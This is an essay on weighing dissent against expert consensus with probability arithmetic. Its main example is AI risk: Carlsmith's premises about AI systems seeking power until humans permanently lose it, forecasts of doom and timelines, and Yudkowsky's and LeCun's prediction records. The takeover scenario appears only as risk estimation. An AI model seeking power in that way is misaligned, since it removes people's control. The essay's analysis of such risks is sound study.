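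Short timelines do best on this test because the claim is about capabilities that researchers measure every few months. Experts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress, which suggests a date between their forecasts. The experts' mistakes already raised the odds on short timelines when they were used as an account of error, so a dissenter shouldn't count them again here. The grading of *AI 2027* is new evidence, which counts against the most aggressive dates but is compatible with the early 2030s, so it should leave the odds on the claim roughly where they were.

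## Measuring how much of a field the dissent rejects

A dissent is narrow if it rejects a single conclusion of a field, and sweeping if it rejects the field's methods or most of its conclusions. The man who thinks the trials left out heavy drinkers has a narrow dissent, because he disagrees with toxicologists about one drug and accepts nearly everything else they believe. His dissent would be sweeping if he thought clinical trials couldn't detect liver damage at all, since he would then disagree with toxicologists about hundreds of drugs.

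A dissenter applies this test by listing everything the experts would have to be wrong about if she were right. The list mainly affects her prior odds of being right, which are usually much lower for a sweeping dissent.

### The arithmetic of joint error

Suppose a dissent requires three expert conclusions to be wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the experts have made all three is

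0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Errors often share a cause, though. If each later error has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the result is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

The table shows how strong the dissenter's evidence would have to be to make her as likely to be right as the experts.

| What the experts must be wrong about | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| One conclusion | 10% | 9 |
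| Three conclusions, with a shared cause | 2.5% | 39 |
| Three unrelated conclusions | 0.1% | 999 |

The chance that all three conclusions are wrong depends heavily on whether they share a cause of error. Suppose there is a 5% chance that toxicologists' main method is badly flawed. Each conclusion has an 80% chance of being wrong if the method is flawed and about a 6% chance if it isn't. Any one conclusion is still about 10% likely to be wrong, and the chance that all three are wrong is 2.6%, almost all of which comes from the case in which the method is flawed. Learning that the method is sound would lower the dissenter's estimate of the chance of three errors to about 1 in 4,000, while learning that it is flawed would raise it to 51%.

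A dissenter who rejects many findings for one shared reason should spend her effort on showing that reason is real, and her explanation has to be as specific as any other account of error. A shared cause can also be tested on cases she hasn't considered. If trials can't detect liver damage, drugs that passed them should harm the liver about as often as drugs that failed. If the drugs that passed are much safer for the liver, her objection fails for all the trials at once.

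### Yudkowsky's ladder of difficulty

Yudkowsky's estimates of how often a person can expect to beat the experts depend on how much work the attempt takes.

| Attempt | How often | His own example |
|---|---|---|
| Siding with one camp in a dispute between experts | Many times | Agreeing with critics of the Bank of Japan |
| Combining existing minority views into something better for one's own use | About once a year, after a few weeks of research | Very bright lights for his wife's winter depression |
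| Improving substantially on a field's knowledge | At most twice in most lives, after years of work | A new decision theory, which others soon improved |

He allows that a few people can have as many as ten successes of the last kind, but he says anyone who counts more than ten is a crackpot. These figures are his impressions, and they don't include the number of failed attempts. One of his own attempts failed when a meal-replacement drink he designed from other people's findings about nutrition didn't help him control his weight.

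Yudkowsky also compares dissent to computer security. An attacker searches a large system for a rare flaw instead of picking 20 lines of code and insisting on finding one there. By the same reasoning, a narrow dissent is more credible if the dissenter looked at many expert conclusions and found one that was unusually weak than if she started with the conclusion she most wanted to reject.

### Whether choosing an expert is easier than being one

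Yudkowsky thinks picking the right expert takes far less work than making an original contribution to a healthy field. He compares the first to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, and the second to winning it. He is right that picking an expert has better odds, since experts have already discarded most of the bad ideas. A random guess among four runners is correct a quarter of the time, while an amateur's new theory may have one chance in a thousand.

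Spectators at a race can look up the runners' previous times and see who crosses the line first. Many expert disputes have no such record, so a layperson can only weigh the arguments, which takes much the same judgement as making them.

Suppose specialists split 80 to 20 on each question, and the majority is right 80% of the time. The average specialist is then right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If an outsider judges just as well, and independently of them, she is right only 35% of the time when she sides with the minority. To raise that to 50%, she would have to be right 80% of the time overall, compared with the average specialist's 68%.

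She needs less skill if the dispute offers evidence that is easier to judge than the arguments. Before siding with the Bank of Japan's critics, Yudkowsky watched for a while to see whose near-term predictions came true. A layperson can check an inflation forecast without being able to make one. His claim is convincing when the camps are fairly evenly matched or have made checkable predictions. It is much less convincing when a small minority has only its arguments to offer. Yudkowsky admits that many people who go looking for good contrarians end up trusting faith healers.

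### Outsiders who solved posted problems

Companies sometimes offer prizes to anyone who can solve their research problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, examined who wins these contests, using 166 problems that 26 firms had posted on the website InnoCentive. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after years of work. Outsiders solved 49, or about 30%.

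Jeppesen and Lakhani also surveyed people who had submitted solutions, and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%.

This effect is small and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 6.6%, and moving from one end of the scale to the other would raise the odds by only about a fifth. Most respondents weren't complete outsiders. Their average rating was 2.9, on a scale where 4 meant the boundary of their field, and 65% had doctorates. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect success to fall again at great distances, because people who felt too far from a problem probably never entered. The problems may also have favoured outsiders, since the firms had presumably solved the ones that suited their own specialists. Firms accepted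 only 75 of roughly 1,640 solutions, or fewer than 5%.

The outsiders who won benefited from the way the firms set the problems. Each firm separated one problem from a larger project and described it in two or three pages, so solvers didn't need to master the rest. The firm also specified what a solution had to achieve, and its scientists judged entries without knowing who sent them. In one case, a laboratory couldn't work out what an abnormality meant for a substance's toxicity, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her own field. She was right about one thing the specialists had missed, and they could check her answer without trusting her judgement over theirs.

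The British Parliament created similar conditions in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea to a stated accuracy. Isaac Newton insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved it with a clock, without having to reject any of Newton's physics.

### When the count misleads

Some sweeping dissents are correct. Anyone who said in 2010 that many published psychology findings were unreliable rejected a large part of the field. When researchers later retested claims from the social and behavioural sciences, only about half replicated. The critics were right about so many findings because they had identified a shared cause, journals' preference for striking results from small samples. Likewise, someone who rejects everything astrologers say needs only one premise, that the positions of the planets don't shape people's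 lives.

A narrow dissent can also depend on a sweeping premise. Suppose someone believes that one homeopathic remedy cures hay fever. Manufacturers dilute many such remedies until probably not one molecule of the original substance remains. If a remedy that dilute works, chemists are wrong about far more than a single product. A dissenter can look for such premises by asking what else would have to be false if her claim were true.

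How much of a field a dissent rejects depends on how many independent mistakes the experts must have made if the dissent is right. Counting premises doesn't measure this, because the same argument can be written with few premises or many. *Defending Alignment* discusses a case for AI catastrophe with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise combines several disputes that longer versions of the argument separate.

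### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand how power would help them. | 65% | 65% |
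| There are strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
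| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He called his numbers unstable, and the result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises.

People with different estimates can use the table to see which premises they disagree on. Someone who lowers the third and fifth premises from 40% to 10% gets 0.3%, close to the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. To reach 95%, someone would need to assign about 99% to each of the six premises.

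### Why multiplying can understate the risk

Moderate doubts about six premises can produce an extreme answer when multiplied together. Someone who thinks each premise about 22% likely will arrive at LeCun's 0.01% without being confident about any of them. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If all six premises deserve 95% and a cautious person assigns each 80%, her answer will be 26% when the right one is 74%.

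It is also hard to judge a premise as if the earlier ones had already come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, they are probably hard to control, so the next premise deserves a higher probability than it seems to deserve today. A shared cause of expert error had the same effect when it raised the chance of three mistakes from 0.1% to 2.5%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith describes his result as a lower bound because AI could seize power even if some of the premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two to account for this. He leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to take power. If two independent routes each had a 5% risk, the total would be nearly 10%.

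In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that figure is much too low. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith should ask how people could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. Under that framing, survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) lists some of them. Developers must solve the technical problem, their organisations must handle the technology safely, and someone must have a strategy that stops anyone else from destroying the world. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

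But multiplying the chances of survival can exaggerate the risk in the same way. Suppose survival depends on meeting three requirements, and there is an 80% chance that humanity handles AI incompetently. Each requirement has a 20% chance of being met if humanity is incompetent and a 90% chance if it is competent. That gives each a 34% chance overall, and treating them as independent gives a 4% chance of survival. The correct figure is 15%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent. Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, and says his argument would fail if people became much more competent about AI than they seem to be about everything else. His confidence therefore depends largely on one judgement about humanity, which is easier to examine than a long list of obstacles.

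### What each claim requires experts to be wrong about

| Claim | What experts would have to be wrong about | Shared cause that defenders can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-risk claim | For superforecasters, the size of the risk. The median AI researcher already agrees. | Superforecasters underestimate AI. |
| Near-certain-doom claim | Whether people can control an AI system's goals, correct failures in time and survive the ones they miss. | Present methods give no real control over goals, and the first serious failure is final. |
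| Short-timelines claim | How fast AI will improve. | Experts underestimate trends in AI. |
| Negligible-risk claim | Every plausible route to extinction. | AI is a tool that people design and control. |

The claim that AI poses a serious risk requires rejecting the least expert opinion. Carlsmith's estimate came out above a few per cent even though he gave none of his first five premises more than 80%, and other routes to catastrophe can only add to his figure. Superforecasters would have to be wrong, but they also disagree with AI researchers, so anyone with a view on the question must reject one group's estimate.

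The claim of near-certain doom is the most sweeping of the four. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds superintelligence, so they don't need Carlsmith's first two premises. His original probabilities for the other four multiply to about 10%. For the product to reach 95%, each would have to be nearly 99%. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the systems Carlsmith considered could be much weaker than a superintelligence. Even so, they must be almost sure of several points that other well-informed people doubt, and the shared cause they propose for these points must hold for all of them.

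Yudkowsky's case for doom is, by his own ranking, an attempt to improve on a field's knowledge, which few people manage more than twice. He has at least put in the years of work this takes. A reader who adopts his conclusion is only choosing a side, but that side is a small minority and makes few checkable predictions, so she needs unusually good judgement to be more likely right than wrong.

At LeCun's figure, the negligible-risk claim is a much wider dissent than it looks. It looks narrow because it rejects only one conclusion, and a single false premise would block Carlsmith's argument. But if extinction could come about in three ways, LeCun must put each at about 0.003% on average. His view that AI is a controllable tool is relevant to systems that seek power, but not to people who misuse AI. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.3% dissents from far less, though many people would think a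 0.3% chance of extinction deserves attention.

People who predict short timelines must believe that experts are wrong about one quantity, but they can accept nearly everything else that AI researchers and economists believe. They also tacitly assume that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to nearly all intellectual work. If it doesn't, AI could keep beating forecasts on benchmarks and still be unable to do many professionals' jobs in the early 2030s.

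## Weighing a personal record of correct dissent

A dissenter who has correctly disagreed with experts before has a better claim to be heard than one who hasn't. Suppose the man who thinks a drug is 70% likely to damage the liver once warned his friends about another drug, which its maker later withdrew. That warning counts in his favour, but how much depends on exactly what he said, what specialists were saying at the time, and how many other drugs he has warned about.

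### What a record must contain

A dissenter must have stated the prediction before anyone knew the answer, ideally in writing and with a probability, because people tend to misremember their old opinions as closer to the truth than they were. His opponents should also be able to agree on whether it came true. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster grades predictions about AI. One requires an AI to write, from a one-paragraph prompt, a text adventure that the forecaster considers as good as a particular game, and two honest judges could easily disagree about that. Another requires an AI to solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which leaves much less room for argument.

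The record also has to include the times he was wrong. If drug makers withdraw one in 40 new drugs, someone who condemned 40 new drugs at random would be right once on average.

A dissenter's predictions must also differ from what the experts said at the time. Nate Silver correctly predicted the winner of every state in the 2012 US presidential election, but Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, points out that Silver's forecasts were much the same as other forecasters', only more precise. His success is good evidence that he can forecast elections, but almost no evidence that he is likely to be right when he disagrees with experts.

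A simple way to score a prediction is to divide the probability the dissenter gave to what happened by the probability the experts gave to it. If he put the chance of the withdrawal at 80% and the experts put it at 10%, the result favours his probabilities over theirs by a factor of 8. If the drug had stayed on sale, the result would have favoured theirs by a factor of 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). If the experts had put the chance of withdrawal at 60%, the withdrawal would have favoured his by a factor of only 1.3.

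### Telling skill from luck

Suppose 1,000 people dissent from expert opinion. Ten of them are skilled and are right 60% of the time, and the other 990 are right 10% of the time. If each person dissents three times, the chance of being right all three times is 0.6³, or 21.6%, for a skilled dissenter and 0.1³, or 0.1%, for anyone else. On average, about 2.2 skilled people and 1.0 of the others will be right all three times, so someone with this record is about 69% likely to be skilled.

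Suppose each person makes ten attempts and mentions only the wins. Almost all the skilled people will have at least three wins to report, but so will about 7% of the others, who far outnumber them.

| Record | Skilled people who have it | Other people who have it | Chance that someone with it is skilled | Chance that their next dissent is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wins in three attempts | 2.2 | 1.0 | 69% | 44% |
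| At least three wins in ten attempts, with the losses unmentioned | 9.9 | 69 | 12% | 16% |
| Exactly three wins in ten attempts | 0.4 | 57 | 0.7% | 10% |

An audience that hears only about three wins can't tell which of these records the dissenter has, whether she hides her losses or journalists never ask about them. A dissenter with no record has a 1% chance of being skilled, and one who reports exactly three wins in ten attempts has a slightly lower chance. Each win multiplies the odds of skill by 6 and each loss divides them by 2.25, so a little over two losses cancel a win.

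Even after a dissenter has been right three times out of three, the experts are still slightly more likely to be right next time, because the dissenter may just have been lucky and because even skilled dissenters are wrong 40% of the time. The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only one dissenter in 1,000 is skilled, a dissenter who has been right three times out of three has just an 18% chance of being skilled. If one in 100 is skilled but the questions are easier, so that unskilled dissenters are right 20% of the time, that chance is 21%.

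### Economists who predicted extreme outcomes

People with one spectacular success often get more attention than people who are usually nearly right. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini warned of a housing bust and a severe recession, and both soon followed. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists some of his later predictions that were wrong. In January 2009 he expected oil to stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he expected the S&P 500, an index of American shares, to fall below 600, but it closed the year above 1,115.

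Roubini could be an unlucky exception. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, looked for a general pattern in forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in the Wall Street Journal's Survey of Economic Forecasts, which asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, and compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

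The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record, missing the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, raised his forecasts for 2005 after visiting a company that couldn't make enough $250 jeans to meet demand. He came first in the survey that year but had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

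This happens because careful forecasters rarely predict extreme outcomes, since such outcomes are rare. Suppose inflation jumps in 2 periods out of 20. A reckless forecaster who predicts a jump in 10 periods chosen at random will average one hit and nine false alarms. A careful forecaster might predict a jump only once, with a 50% chance of being right, and so would average half as many hits.

Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions don't indicate competence at all, and that even two in a row are probably a fluke. The second claim agrees with the example of the 1,000 dissenters, where two wins out of two make skill only 27% likely. The first is too strong as a general rule, because each win in that example does make skill more likely, as long as people also count the losses.

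The finding doesn't apply equally to every dissenter. Denrell himself contrasts trading shares with the Olympic 100 metres, which nobody wins by luck, and a dissenter deserves more credit for succeeding in a field where skill matters that much. Someone who departs from expert opinion once a decade also differs from an economist who habitually makes extreme forecasts. The economists gave single figures, whereas a dissenter can give a probability. If she says a recession is 20% likely when her colleagues say 5%, she disagrees with them substantially without making an extreme forecast. Denrell and Fang also measured ability by average accuracy over many forecasts, so their result isn't evidence against someone whose complete record is good.

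It also helps to know how a dissenter responded when she was proved wrong. Beshears and Milkman studied stock analysts whose forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings had differed from the consensus and proved wrong. These analysts then adjusted their full-year forecasts less than analysts who had stayed close to the consensus, which on average made their forecasts less accurate. A dissenter who can name a belief she dropped after being proved wrong is less likely to be making this mistake.

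### The correct contrarian cluster

Most dissenters have too few settled predictions to calculate anything from. Yudkowsky suggested a way round this in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He expects people who hold one contrarian view to be more likely to hold others. Someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center, for example, is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. Among contrarians, he hopes to find a smaller cluster who dissent because they reason well, and who should therefore tend to be right on other questions too.

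To find them, he would ask about disputes whose answers he considers certain. He is certain that God doesn't exist, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and that there could be no "zombies" physically identical to people but without consciousness. He imagined polling 10,000 intellectuals on these three questions and many open ones. If the people who agreed with him on all three were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion more seriously. He also suggested asking 1,000 economists about many-worlds and checking whether those who accept it have different expectations about the economy.

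The method needs correct answers to unresolved disputes. If experts already agree, people can get the answer right by deferring, and the question doesn't measure dissent. If experts disagree, as physicists do about many-worlds, whoever writes the questions has to rely on their own judgement. The poll may then identify people who think like Yudkowsky, whether or not they are right. When a reader objected that many people can't follow the mathematics of many-worlds, Yudkowsky replied that the chosen answers only have to be true, and that respondents can reach them however they like. That is a fair reply about difficulty, but it doesn't address doubts about whether many-worlds is true.

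Yudkowsky himself noticed another problem, that his three questions have more in common with one another than with a subject like nutrition. Suppose 10% of contrarians reason carefully and get each question right 80% of the time, while the rest get it right half the time. If the questions are independent, three correct answers raise the chance that someone is a careful reasoner from 10% to 31%. If a single talent for abstract argument determines all three answers, they count as one question, and the chance rises only to 15%. It would still be unclear whether someone who reasons carefully about consciousness is better than other people at judging a drug.

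Past disputes would make a better test. For example, a researcher could find people who wrote in 2010 that many published psychology findings were unreliable, and score their other dissents from the same period. The researcher would choose people based on a dated statement and a later result, so the test wouldn't require trusting anyone's opinion about quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky himself usually preferred to analyze the arguments, and thought general indicators of this kind should only supplement that analysis.

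### Whether knowing how to reason is evidence of reasoning well

A dissenter without a record may point to her training instead. Yudkowsky has studied Bayes's rule and the common biases, has practised avoiding those biases, and expects to do better than people who haven't. He also notes that in many laboratory tests of a bias, about 10% of undergraduates don't show it, and he thinks that with practice he could be as free of overconfidence as they are.

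Hanson (2017), in *Why Be Contrarian?*, objects that Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people who know these methods judge better in practice, or that the advantage is large enough to justify the disagreements he defends. To pick the right side in a dispute between experts, a person has to judge better than the experts, not just better than the general public, and the experts may also know about sunk costs and Bayes's rule. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky really relies on a belief that he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. People on every side of many disputes say the same about themselves, and most of them must be mistaken.

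The point about size is the most damaging. Suppose training lets a person pick the right side in 55% of expert disputes, when guessing would get 50%. If the majority of experts has an 80% chance of being right, her siding with the minority lowers that chance only to 77%.

The evidence about undergraduates doesn't help Yudkowsky's case much either, since the 10% who avoid one bias may not be the same people who avoid the next. Hanson agrees with him that people can often improve on official advice, for example by buying index funds when advisers recommend active investment. But he attributes this to the advisers' incentives, so it doesn't require better reasoning, and it doesn't help people choose between experts who disagree.

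This doesn't show that training is useless. Anyone who believes training helps can test that by asking trained and untrained people to predict how expert disputes will end, then comparing how many each group gets right.

### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky's record

The longest argument about a personal record in AI risk began in 2022, soon after Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the risk for a long time. His main evidence was five of Yudkowsky's earlier beliefs.

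| Date | What Yudkowsky believed | Garfinkel's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default lead to human extinction. | Wrong |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. | Wrong |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would probably build an AI that rewrote itself and quickly transformed the world. | Very likely wrong |
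| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI catastrophe justified a probability of around 50%. | Overconfident, because the arguments had important gaps |
| 2016 | Theorems about consistent preferences strongly support the case for AI risk. | Overconfident, if later critics are right |

Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account when judging his own forecasts, although he had disowned his pre-2003 work. The evidence becomes more disputable further down the table. Garfinkel later said of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he would add caveats to the 2016 example or leave it out.

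Garfinkel chose only failures. He called the examples "cherry-picked" and expected a full review of Yudkowsky's record to look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. That justifies publishing the list, but it doesn't make the list representative. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 independent bold claims and gives each an 80% chance. She has a 93% chance of getting at least two wrong, so a critic who looks for two failures will almost always find them.

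The prediction from 1999 is still more informative than an ordinary failed prediction because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view. He was nearly sure that people would deliberately misuse a new technology powerful enough to destroy the planet, he expected that technology soon, and few experts agreed. But he was only about 20, which is a good reason to discount the prediction.

Garfinkel's list also includes little about what experts believed at each date. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky's opponent, Hanson, expected computing power and data to matter more than Yudkowsky expected. Hanson's view has held up well, but Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points. A full comparison would have to credit Yudkowsky for taking AI risk seriously many years before most AI researchers did.

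Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied instead that anyone who breaks new ground must expect a mixed record, and that researchers with cleaner records had mostly never made big claims. He therefore thought people should use Yudkowsky's work to decide which ideas to take seriously. He considered it better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list that the effective altruism community had, over a long period, moved towards Yudkowsky's views. He also warned that scoring people on their public statements favours those who defer to others before speaking over those who report their own impressions.

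Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually accurate probabilities. He accepted that Yudkowsky was original, but by 2022 the people Garfinkel was addressing already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. A commenter pointed out that work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases loses less than half its value if AI doom is less than 50% likely, but is worth 10,000 times less than it would be without the AI danger if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway.

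Ngo is persuasive about ideas, but a reader who wants to know whether doom is nearly certain needs a probability. On probabilities, the two men disagree less than they seem to. Ngo also considered Yudkowsky systematically overconfident, and proposed correcting for this before deferring to him. In one example he halved Yudkowsky's confidence, from 90% to 45%, and a reader who made a correction of that size would no longer think doom almost certain.

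### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky also has a success that meets most of the requirements for a record. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or higher, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%.

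In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano worked out in advance how much each outcome should count. If an AI won gold, that would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, that would be about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favor, because he had given that outcome 92% to Yudkowsky's 84%, a factor of 1.1.

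In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved the same five of the six problems at that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. The deadline had been slightly unclear. On the page for a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he and Yudkowsky had at different times given it as the end of 2025 and as the contest itself. According to a commenter, Christiano accepted that the result counted. He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. The 2025 systems did not solve that year's hardest problem, but this doesn't affect the comparison because Yudkowsky had given no figure for it.

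Yudkowsky therefore won, but by a modest amount and on an outcome he also thought unlikely. He did better than the experts in the 2022 tournament, who answered a similar question, by a factor of about 1.9, and better than its superforecasters by about 7. It is less clear that he disagreed with most AI researchers. One commenter who took his side of the bet thought most people in deep learning would have said more than 16%.

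The result is weak evidence about whether AI will be deadly. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%, which would support one of Yudkowsky's longstanding views. But Christiano thought the question revealed little about the deeper nature of intelligence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. That makes the medal weak evidence of progress in mid-2025.

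### What sceptics have predicted

People who doubt AI's power or danger have made mistakes too. In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun argued that a language model could never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that correct answers don't prove understanding of the physical world, but that is a much weaker claim than his original prediction.

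The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. AI has since passed many tests it was failing then, though it still makes some of the basic errors he complained about. His prediction had no date or measure, so nobody can score it definitively. Hanson made a clearer mistake when he praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules. Garfinkel considers the project a dead end.

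These examples deserve the same discount as Garfinkel's, because critics remember them as failures. They can't show how often sceptics are right. Publicly announced bets are harder to select after the event. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with Michael Vassar, and the 2025 result went against him. But he is one person, and doubting that AI would win a medal is different from thinking it harmless.

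LeCun also has one of the best records of dissent in computer science. He kept working on neural networks when most AI researchers had given up on them, and he was right. But Hinton and Bengio did the same, and they disagree with him about the danger of AI, so their shared success can't show who is right about that danger.

### The records behind the four claims

The claim that AI poses a serious risk hardly depends on anyone's record, because even a low probability of catastrophe is enough to support it. Even Garfinkel, while criticising Yudkowsky, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

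The claim that doom is nearly certain depends much more on a personal record, since most well-informed people who have studied the arguments give far lower figures. Suppose a reader starts from 20%, the median of the worried experts in the 2023 debates, and wants to reach 95% purely by trusting Yudkowsky. The odds would have to rise by a factor of 76. That would take more than six independent wins as large as the one against Christiano, all relevant to whether AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky has one win of that size, on a different question, along with two clear failures and several disputed ones. His early concern about AI is a good reason to read his arguments, but his record shouldn't raise a reader's confidence in near-certain doom.

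People who expect short timelines have the best recent record, because AI has repeatedly improved faster than most experts predicted. But much of this evidence has already been counted in the claim's favour, and Yudkowsky's win on the Olympiad question concerns the same event that the superforecasters misjudged. A fair count must also include older forecasts, such as Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that AI would surpass human level by about 2010. Together, these records might justify slightly raising the odds of short timelines.

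LeCun's record adds no support to the claim that the risk from AI is negligible. Hinton and Bengio share his great success, and his mistake about language models concerned what AI would be able to do. If he expects AI to be safe partly because he thinks present methods will remain limited, that mistake counts slightly against him.

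## Predicting where expert opinion will move

If a dissenter can foresee what experts will believe once they know more, she has a reason to believe it now. Suppose toxicologists put the chance that a new heart drug damages the liver at 20%, and a large trial will report next year. A nurse who works on the trial has seen more jaundiced patients than she expected, and thinks the toxicologists are equally likely to end up at 80% or at 10%. If she trusts the view they will hold after the trial, her own figure today should be the average:

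0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

The nurse rejects the experts' current view in favor of the one she expects them to adopt. She is still deferring to experts, so even a firm believer in deference can accept her reasoning. But it is difficult to predict which view the experts will adopt.

### Why a foreseeable change should happen now

The average follows from the rules of probability. Let H be the claim that the drug is harmful, and let E be the trial finding extra liver damage. Then

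P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of harm if the trial finds extra damage. The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs the nurse could hold after the trial, weighted by how likely each is. If her belief today differs from that average, she has made a mistake.

Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates it with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Fleeing and staying can't both make guilt more likely. A dissenter makes the same mistake if he would treat experts moving towards his view as vindication and experts moving away from it as closed-mindedness.

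The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related rule in 1984, the reflection principle. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is a person's credence in A now and Cr₁ is her credence later. If she learned only that she would later be 80% sure of A, she should be 80% sure now. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) connects the principle with accuracy. If someone's later credence can only be 10% or 30%, then 30% is closer to both than 50% is, so she has no good reason to stay at 50%.

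The rule applies to the toxicologists too. If they agree that they will end up at either 80% or 10%, their current estimate of 20% implies a one-in-seven chance of ending at 80%. The nurse puts that chance at one in two, so she and the toxicologists disagree about what the trial will find, and within a year they will know who was right.

### Predictable directions and their limits

The rule requires the average of a person's possible later beliefs to equal her current belief, but she can often predict which way her belief will move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a small chance that her confidence will drop to zero, so her average later belief is still 99%. Steady movement in one direction therefore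 doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

A belief can predictably rise only so far. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that her credence will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise the average of her possible future credences would exceed her present one, even if her credence fell to zero in every other case.

### Why expecting vindication proves little

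The man who thinks another drug 70% likely to damage the liver can also predict that specialists will move toward his view. If a decisive trial is coming, he should expect a 70% chance that it convinces them the drug is harmful and a 30% chance that it convinces them the drug is safe. On average, then, he should expect them to put the probability of harm at 70% after the trial, which is his own estimate now. A specialist who now puts it at 10% should, by the same calculation, expect an average of 10%.

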